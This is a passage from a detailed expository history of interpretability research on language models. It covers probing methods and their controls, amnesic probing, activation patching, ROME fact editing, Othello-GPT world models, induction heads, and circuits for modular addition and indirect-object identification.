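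$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{j=m+1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j}$$

where $q_j$ is the probability that the latest probe, trained only on earlier portions, gives to the correct label of example $j$. The total is small if the probe predicts well after few examples. Voita and Titov also tried a second code, which counts the cost of sending the probe's own parameters, and got similar results.

They compared the two measures on real parts of speech and on Hewitt and Liang's random labels:

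| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real / random | Kilobits: real / random |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

Measured by description length, layer 0 encodes the real labels better than the random ones, as expected, whereas accuracy gives the opposite ranking. Description length was also more stable. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly at layer 0 in eight cases, and description length in none. Changing only the random seed reversed the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2.

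For parts of speech, selectivity favours layer 2 and description length favours layer 1. They disagree because a layer gains selectivity when it makes words harder to identify, even if the real labels become no easier to learn, whereas description length depends only on how hard the real labels are to learn. Description length therefore measures more directly how easily a probe can learn parts of speech from a layer. *Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes reporting accuracy and complexity together, and preferring a representation if no other offers a probe that is both more accurate and simpler.

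### No more information than the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, thought that restraining probes was a mistake. If probing is supposed to measure how much information a representation $R$ contains about a property $T$, the natural quantity is their mutual information:

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once you know the representation. A probe's average error in bits can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so the probe with the lowest error gives the closest estimate, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues also saw no reason to penalise memorising, which is a large part of how people learn words.

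They then showed that this quantity says nothing about the model. A computation cannot add information about its input, so BERT's activations contain at most as much about $T$ as the sentence $S$. If different sentences always produce different activations, one could in principle work backwards from the activations to the sentence, so nothing gets lost either. Therefore

$$I(T; \text{BERT}(S)) = I(T; S)$$

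With an ideal probe, every result would be a fact about language rather than about the model. For example, the probe could decode whether a sentence's third word rhymes with its last even if the model did not use rhyme.

The argument assumes that no two sentences produce the same activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for models that predict the next token. This includes most current language models but not BERT. They showed that with random starting parameters and ordinary training, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same final activation. They also made billions of comparisons across six models without finding two prompts that did, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations at a single layer.

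Pimentel and colleagues still ran experiments, comparing BERT in eleven languages with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 bits and fastText's vectors to 0.39. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the languages. In Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits, which should be impossible, because BERT's activation determines the word and the word determines the fastText vector. BERT's activations contained the information, but the probe could not learn to extract it from the available examples. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that future work should focus on defining ease of extraction.

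One defense of simple probes is that the layers after an activation are not ideal decoders either. An attention head computes its query, key and value as weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream, after rescaling them. It can therefore pick up a property that lies along a direction, but not one that takes an elaborate calculation to recover. A linear probe roughly tests what a head could read, whereas a probe powerful enough to reconstruct the sentence can also find properties that a head could not.

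*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) provides the mathematics for this, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies it to representations. You choose a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors and ask how much a representation $Z$ helps the best of them to predict $Y$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$$

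Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average error, in bits, that any permitted predictor achieves. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, $\mathcal{V}$-information is ordinary mutual information, and no layer can increase it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictors, a layer can increase it a great deal, as with the falling error rates that Alain and Bengio reported. Choosing $\mathcal{V}$ still requires judging what later layers can do. Feed-forward blocks, for instance, can combine directions in ways a linear probe cannot.

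### What careful studies report now

A good study now compares a probe's accuracy with baselines that have no access to what the model learned, such as an untrained network or the text alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a classifier on short character sequences from the text. If such a classifier matches the probe, there is no need to assume the model's activations encode anything deeper. The paper also trains probes on shuffled labels, which should do no better than chance.

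A control has to test for the specific shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting an activation's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

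When a linear probe fails, a more flexible one can show whether the linear probe was too simple. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran this check and found that a small neural network recovered nothing the linear probe had missed. Testing every layer and reporting the best one makes the result look better than it is, so *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) also reports scores for layers chosen in advance and corrects for the number of tests.

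Even the wording of the prompts used to build a probe can decide the outcome. Several groups have tried to measure whether models detect that they are being tested. They average the activations on prompts that announce a test, subtract the average for ordinary prompts, and use the difference as a probe direction. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built 36 versions of this probe for each of four Qwen2.5 models, varying only the wording around identical tasks. The score rose with model size in 21 versions and fell in 15. The conflicting trends reported by two earlier studies both fell within this range. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores. Noël concludes that one choice of wording cannot support a comparison between models, but not that models fail to represent being tested.

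Held-out sentences from the same source are a weak test too, because any shortcut that works in training will probably work on them. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) trained two syntactic probes on normal sentences and tested them on grammatical sentences made of invented words. One probe's average score across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa fell by 15.4 points. With the other, BERT's advantage over a baseline shrank by 53%. The probes may have relied on the meanings of words, or the models may encode grammar less clearly when the words are unfamiliar. Either way, the scores on normal sentences overstated how well the method would work on other kinds of text.

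To learn whether the model uses what the probe finds, researchers still have to intervene, for example by removing the information, an approach that *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) contrasts with decoding. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026), probes trained on controlled descriptions of where things are beat an untrained baseline on more natural sentences, including some in Italian, Spanish and French. After this and other tests, the researchers intervened by pushing the model's activations along the probes' directions. In the middle layers, pushing one way made the correct token more likely, and pushing the other way made it less likely.

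## 2020–2023: changing internal states to see what the model uses

From 2020 on, researchers increasingly altered a model's activations or weights and measured how the output changed, to test whether the model uses the information that probes find in it.

### Erasing what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse once that information is gone. To erase it, they trained a linear probe for part of speech and removed the directions it used. For a direction $v$ of length one, this means replacing each activation $h$ with

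$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

which sets the value along $v$ to zero and leaves the rest alone. A new probe could usually still find some of the information along other directions. They removed those too, and repeated the process until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label.

They first did this to BERT's final activations, from which it predicts words. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so it normally predicted 94% of words correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

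| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions erased |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
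| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet BERT's predictions were no worse when that information was removed. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing a property hurt predictions (the rank correlation was about 0.09). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase boundary result shows that a model need not use what a probe can read at a given layer. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words and erased phrase boundaries from the middle layers instead, predictions got somewhat worse.

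Hiding the words also showed which predictions depend on part of speech. Without part-of-speech information, BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences it predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "say" in place of "of". The larger drop for determiners makes sense, because knowing a word's part of speech narrows the choices much more when the word is one of a few determiners than when it is one of thousands of nouns.

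The result for grammatical links is less reliable. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations destroys nearly everything in them, and removing random directions did almost as much harm. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For two of them, random removal did more damage than the original erasure method.

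They then tried two newer methods that remove only one direction per label, or 41 for grammatical links. Mean projection finds each direction by taking the difference between the average activation of words with the label and the average of all other words. It cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 79%, while removing 41 random directions made almost no difference. The other method, LEACE, cut accuracy to 87%. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical links, but most of the original fall to 7% probably came from damage to other information. All three methods erase only what a linear probe could read, so the model may still recover the property in some other way.

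### Copying activations from one run into another

Erasing a property affects every activation that carries it. To learn which components matter, researchers borrowed a method from medical statistics that separates a treatment's direct and indirect effects. If a drug gives some patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for them also affects the disease, the drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this reasoning to language models, treating the input as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin.

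Vig et al. (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2 models. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a "he"-to-"she" ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it had for "man". To measure the direct effect, they put "man" in the prompt and held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

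A few components accounted for most of the bias. On a set of sentences with two people and an ambiguous pronoun, changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads affected the bias as much as changing all of them.

Researchers can run a model on the same sentence with and without a change to the model's internal states, so each sentence serves as its own control. A doctor cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated, which is why James Lind needed men with similar cases for his scurvy trial.

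Setting a component to its value from another run is activation patching, the technique that Yao and colleagues later used on the agreement circuit. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. Here is how it would work for subject–verb agreement, with invented numbers:

1. In the clean run, you give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and save its activations. The logit of "are" exceeds that of "is" by 4.
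2. In the corrupted run, you give it "The key to the cabinet". The difference is now −3, so the model prefers "is".
3. In the patched run, you give it "The key to the cabinet" again, but replace the output of one attention head with its output from the clean run. The difference rises to 2.5.

The share of the effect that the patch restores is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.5 - (-3)}{4 - (-3)} = \frac{5.5}{7} \approx 79\%$$

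You then repeat the third run for every other head, or for every layer and position, to see where patches have large effects. The shares of the effect that different patches restore need not add up to 100%. For example, if some neurons detect the plural and a head carries their signal to the last position, patching either the neurons or the head may restore most of the effect.

Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference in logits rather than the probability of the right answer, here "are", because probability can miss components that make that answer less likely. If the corrupted run already gives "are" a probability near zero, a patch can barely lower it further.

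### Why patching experiments disagree

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Replacing "keys" with "key" tests for number, but replacing "keys" with "doors" would show nothing about agreement, because the subject would still be plural. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching between this prompt and "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark, while patching between it and an Italian version finds those that deal with the language.

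The direction of the patch also affects which components seem to matter. Suppose heads A and B both copy the plural from "keys" to the last position, and either is enough to produce "are". Restoring either head's clean output in the corrupted run produces "are", which suggests that both heads matter. Putting either head's corrupted output into the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still supplies the plural, and this suggests that neither matters. If the model instead needs both signals, restoring only one doesn't produce "are", but corrupting either one breaks agreement.

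Researchers often treat restoring a component as a test of whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and corrupting it as a test of whether it is necessary. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score the answers of other models, uses these labels and applies corruption by default. The label "sufficient" can mislead, because restoring a component late in the network also restores the results it received from earlier components. In the extreme case, restoring the residual stream at "cabinet" after the last layer always scores 100%, because the model computes its logits from nothing else.

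Models can also compensate for a disabled part. When McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated, even in models that had not been trained with parts randomly switched off. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70%. At that rate, disabling a head that normally adds 3 to the difference in logits would reduce the difference by only 0.9. A small effect from disabling a part therefore does not show that the part normally contributes little.

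*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains further ways in which patching can mislead when it changes a single direction within a component rather than the whole component.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

It is hard to say what a model of English should represent. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, avoided this problem by training a small GPT model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A person would look at the board to see which moves are legal.

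The model, Othello-GPT, learned to predict the next move from 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares with no board shown. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained a version without any of the games that open on square C5, a quarter of all possible games. That version's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time, so the model had not simply memorised games.

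They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% error of linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the model's best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

To test whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues picked a disc and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified it as the opposite colour. Later layers partly undid the change, since they could still draw on unaltered activations from earlier moves, so the researchers had to repeat the edit layer by layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with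 it, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones.

The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, where mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards could not have appeared in training, so this is strong evidence that the model works out legal moves from something like an internal board.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the model represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Black discs are "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so no single direction represents black throughout the game. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

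This made the edits much simpler. The earlier method adjusted activations step by step, but now adding one fixed vector at each layer could turn "yours" into "mine". The average number of mistakes fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly fewer than with the earlier method.

The model's internal board explains only part of what it does. In the second half of a game, probes could often decode the correct moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may use shortcuts at this stage, since most of the few remaining empty squares are likely to be legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these positions, so the model probably combines several methods.

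Othello-GPT is a tiny model with one task, but the result does not depend on its design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned similar representations of the board.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where the model stores such facts in its 1.5 billion parameters. They used a variant of patching that they called causal tracing. They added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" instead of swapping in another landmark. They then restored one activation at a time and measured the probability of the right answer.

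Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward blocks seemed to account for most of this recovery. Restoring their contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's whole name, and that attention heads later copy the result to the end of the prompt. If this is right, changing one of those blocks should change the fact the model outputs.

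The second half of a feed-forward block multiplies a list of neuron values $k$ by a matrix $W$ and adds the result to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treated $W$ as a memory, in which $k$ identifies the subject and $Wk$ holds the information stored about it. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), has three steps.

They first record the neuron values at the end of "Space Needle" in about 50 short random contexts and average them. The average, $k_*$, identifies the subject. They then search for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when asked for the location, without changing much how it completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, they change the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$:

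$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the fraction's denominator and the $Wk_*$ terms, leaving $v_*$. For any other subject with neuron values $k$, the output shifts in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$. The matrix $C$ records which neuron values tend to occur together in Wikipedia text, and multiplying by its inverse keeps the disturbance to other memories as small as possible.

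On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. On a harder test with false statements, ROME's edits carried over to rephrased questions without changing answers about other subjects, while rival methods did only one or the other. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm their account of where the model stores facts.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

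If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, already knew. They traced each fact to find how strongly each layer carried it, then used ROME to edit the fact at nine different layers.

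Hase and colleagues found that stronger causal tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default for the model being edited, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

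Those percentages make the contrast look starker than it is. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But the paper also tested three other editing methods, and other tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation, and that was on an artificial task that used the same noisy prompts as the tracing.

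A likely explanation is that a large enough addition to the residual stream at one layer can outweigh the contributions of several others. Meng and colleagues had already guessed that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. Hase and colleagues go a little further and suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that some just happen to. On this view, tracing finds where a model carries a fact, while editing finds where a change can override it, even if the model doesn't normally store the fact there.

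Many studies supported a claim about where a model stores information by editing the model at that place. A successful edit shows that changing that place is enough to alter the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the place is special unless the researchers also edit other places and fail to get the same effect.

Tracing did help in the development of ROME. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where edits work better on average than at other tokens. However, how sharply tracing picks out the middle layers depends on how the prompts are corrupted. Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL and compared noise with swapping landmarks, for instance "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur with ordinary text. They do not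 dismiss the results from noise, though, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak.

Researchers still use ROME to edit models, but they often skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026) tests whether editing methods can change a model's moral judgements, and applies ROME at a default layer without tracing. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) studies how to detect such edits. ROME adds a matrix formed by multiplying one column by one row, which leaves a pattern in the weights that can reveal which layer was edited and what kind of fact was changed.

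### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

The edits to Othello-GPT show that it uses an internal representation of the board to choose legal moves, but not that it would use that representation for other tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by giving trained models new tasks. They assigned each Othello position a 0 or a 1 at random and fine-tuned a model on a small sample of these labels. A model that represents games as board positions should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and often give different answers for different positions.

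On the first measure, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, about the same as an untrained one (0.71). On the second, it scored 0.62, worse than the untrained one's 0.84. The trained models tended to confuse positions that have the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong, but its board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

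This does not contradict the earlier experiments. Li and colleagues changed the activations of a trained model and observed which moves it chose, whereas Vafa and colleagues measured what a model learns when given a new task. A model can use enough information about the board to find legal moves without relying on the full board for every new task.

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' orbits from geometry in the seventeenth century, but only Isaac Newton's later laws explained why the planets move that way. In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

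They then trained the model further to output the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, this force depends on the masses of the sun and the planet and on the distance $r$ between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The model's answers were poor. Vafa and colleagues took its predictions for five different samples of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit each set. The program found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simpler predictor, the same program recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

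Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call this the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They argue that interpretability studies the model, not the world, so it cannot extract a law of nature that the model never learned. Their argument is right, but the experiment showed only that the model did not learn to output forces correctly from a limited number of examples. It did not examine the model's activations for forces. The test was also demanding, because the force on a light planet depends on the planet's mass, while its path hardly does. Tracking that mass may therefore have done little to help the model predict positions.

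A different network might do better. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravitation from orbits. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined why an ordinary transformer fails. They argue that its inductive biases, the kinds of solution it tends toward when several fit the data, guide whether it learns something like Kepler's geometry or something like Newton's laws.

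## 2021–2025: reverse-engineering circuits

The edits to Othello-GPT showed that the model uses an internal board, but not how it works out the board from a list of moves. From 2021 on, a growing group of researchers tried to recover whole algorithms from trained networks. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the usual description of this aim to a 2021 paper from the AI company Anthropic that compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

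### Two communities

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, while studying image classifiers at OpenAI. At the time, most interpretability work on images used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier's answer. Many researchers had begun to doubt these maps, and Olah wanted to distinguish his study of neurons and weights from work that used them.

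Researchers in language processing had studied the insides of networks since about 2016, often by intervening on them, and had run their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. The people who began reverse-engineering circuits in 2021 mostly came from outside that field, and many hoped that understanding language models would reduce an existential risk from AI. Until mid-2023 they published mainly on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, so the two groups often missed each other's work. In 2023 the language researcher Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". One popular guide credited activation patching to the ROME paper, although Vig and colleagues had used it two years earlier.

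Many researchers from the older community have since adopted the label "mechanistic", partly because students and funders look for it, and its meaning has become vague as a result. Strictly, it describes work that identifies the causal steps between a network's input and output, but some people use it for all interpretability research. Some researchers want to reserve it for accounts of the complete path from input to output, which would exclude most of the early work that made the term popular.

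### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a pair of attention heads that together continue a repeated sequence. For example, given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they make the model more likely to predict "sat".

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds information to each position about the token before it. The residual stream at "sat" now records that "cat" came just before.
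2. At the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches positions preceded by "cat". The match is "sat".
3. The induction head copies information about "sat" to the current position, which raises the logit of "sat".

This works for any tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training, so the two heads implement a rule rather than just storing common phrases. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on repeated random sequences, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit.

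They suspected that such heads, or fuzzier versions of them, account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve later predictions. To measure this, they compared a model's loss, $-\ln p$ for the correct token, at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In every model with more than one layer, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

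Induction heads formed during the same period of training. The models also got better at completing "The Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The timing alone could mislead. Models might learn at this stage to combine layers in general, which would help induction heads and other mechanisms alike. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each position's key also included some of the key before it:

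$$\tilde{k}_j = s\,k_j + (1 - s)\,k_{j-1}$$

where the model learns $s$, a number between 0 and 1. With these keys, a single head can find the token after an earlier "cat" without help from another layer. One-layer models, which had never shown much in-context learning, now acquired it, and deeper models acquired it sooner.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested the effect of removing heads from trained models. In small models without feed-forward blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. The paper did not run this test on its large models and describes its evidence for them as correlational.

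*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the removal of induction heads in somewhat larger models, using artificial token sequences. Without these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good causal evidence that models need induction heads to pick up patterns in a sequence. It doesn't settle how they learn a new task, such as translation, from a few examples in the prompt.

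Theorists have also begun to explain why induction heads form when they do. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified transformer, the training time needed for these heads to form grows with the square of the context length.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, chose a problem small enough that they could explain nearly completely how a network solves it. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those, but it took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

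The network turned out to place numbers on circles. For a frequency $k$, it represents the number $a$ by the sine and cosine of the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and a full turn leads back to the start, just as the remainder returns to 0 after 112. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are the angles of the two numbers, the attention and feed-forward layers compute

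$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha \cos\beta - \sin\alpha \sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha \sin\beta + \sin\alpha \cos\beta$$

and the output weights compare the result with the angle $\gamma = w_k c$ of every possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta - \gamma) = \cos\gamma \cos(\alpha + \beta) + \sin\gamma \sin(\alpha + \beta)$$

This is the cosine of $w_k(a+b-c)$, which equals 1 only for the right answer. On a single circle, some wrong answers score very close to 1. With $k = 14$, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. The network avoids this by adding up the cosines for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 only about 1.4.

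Several tests confirmed this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the logits. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Nanda and colleagues also kept only the ten directions in the neuron activations that carry the sines and cosines of the sums, which halved the loss. This is the most convincing result, because discarding everything else should have made the network worse if the account had missed something important. Removing those ten directions instead raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random (4.73).

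Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues work out what happened during grokking. They measured how well earlier versions of the network did using only the final network's five frequencies. The circuit had formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Performance on those pairs jumped afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. However, this measure requires knowing the final frequencies, so it could not have predicted the jump.

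### The clock and the pizza

Other networks solve the same problem differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles. The standard kind then added the angles, much as Nanda and colleagues had found. The paper calls this algorithm the Clock. The other kind, whose attention weights could not vary with the input, used a different algorithm called the Pizza.

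The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and works out which "slice" it falls in. If the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and the slice is hard to tell. The logits therefore contain an extra factor that depends on the difference between the numbers:

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

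When Zhong and colleagues left the second network only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. It got every sum wrong at certain differences between $a$ and $b$, as the formula predicts. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference in this way.

For each circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the second network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who tested only the Clock formula could have mistaken it for a decent but incomplete explanation. They could not have found the mistake by looking at the circles alone, because both networks have them.

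Zhong and colleagues also found some networks that used neither algorithm and others that used several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more abstract description that fits all such networks. Schiffman later recommended a similar approach for language models.

### Mary and John

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research tried to explain how a real language model, GPT-2 small, performs a task in ordinary English. The task is to supply the indirect object at the end of a sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the right answer is "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

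They worked backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes directly to another. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, where no name appears twice. This led them to 26 attention heads in seven groups:

| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | Copy information about "John" from the position before |
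| Duplicate-token | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | second "John" | Attend to "went", using the previous-token heads, and also signal where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | Copy these signals from the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
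| Negative name mover | final "to" | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | Supply the name if the name movers are missing |

Together, the heads find the name that occurs twice, exclude it and output the other one. The induction heads mark a position here instead of predicting the next token as they usually do, so a head's behaviour on one task is an unreliable guide to its behaviour on another.

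Removing all the name movers at once cut the logit gap by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Such redundancy makes it hard to know whether a circuit includes everything the model uses, so Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in three ways.

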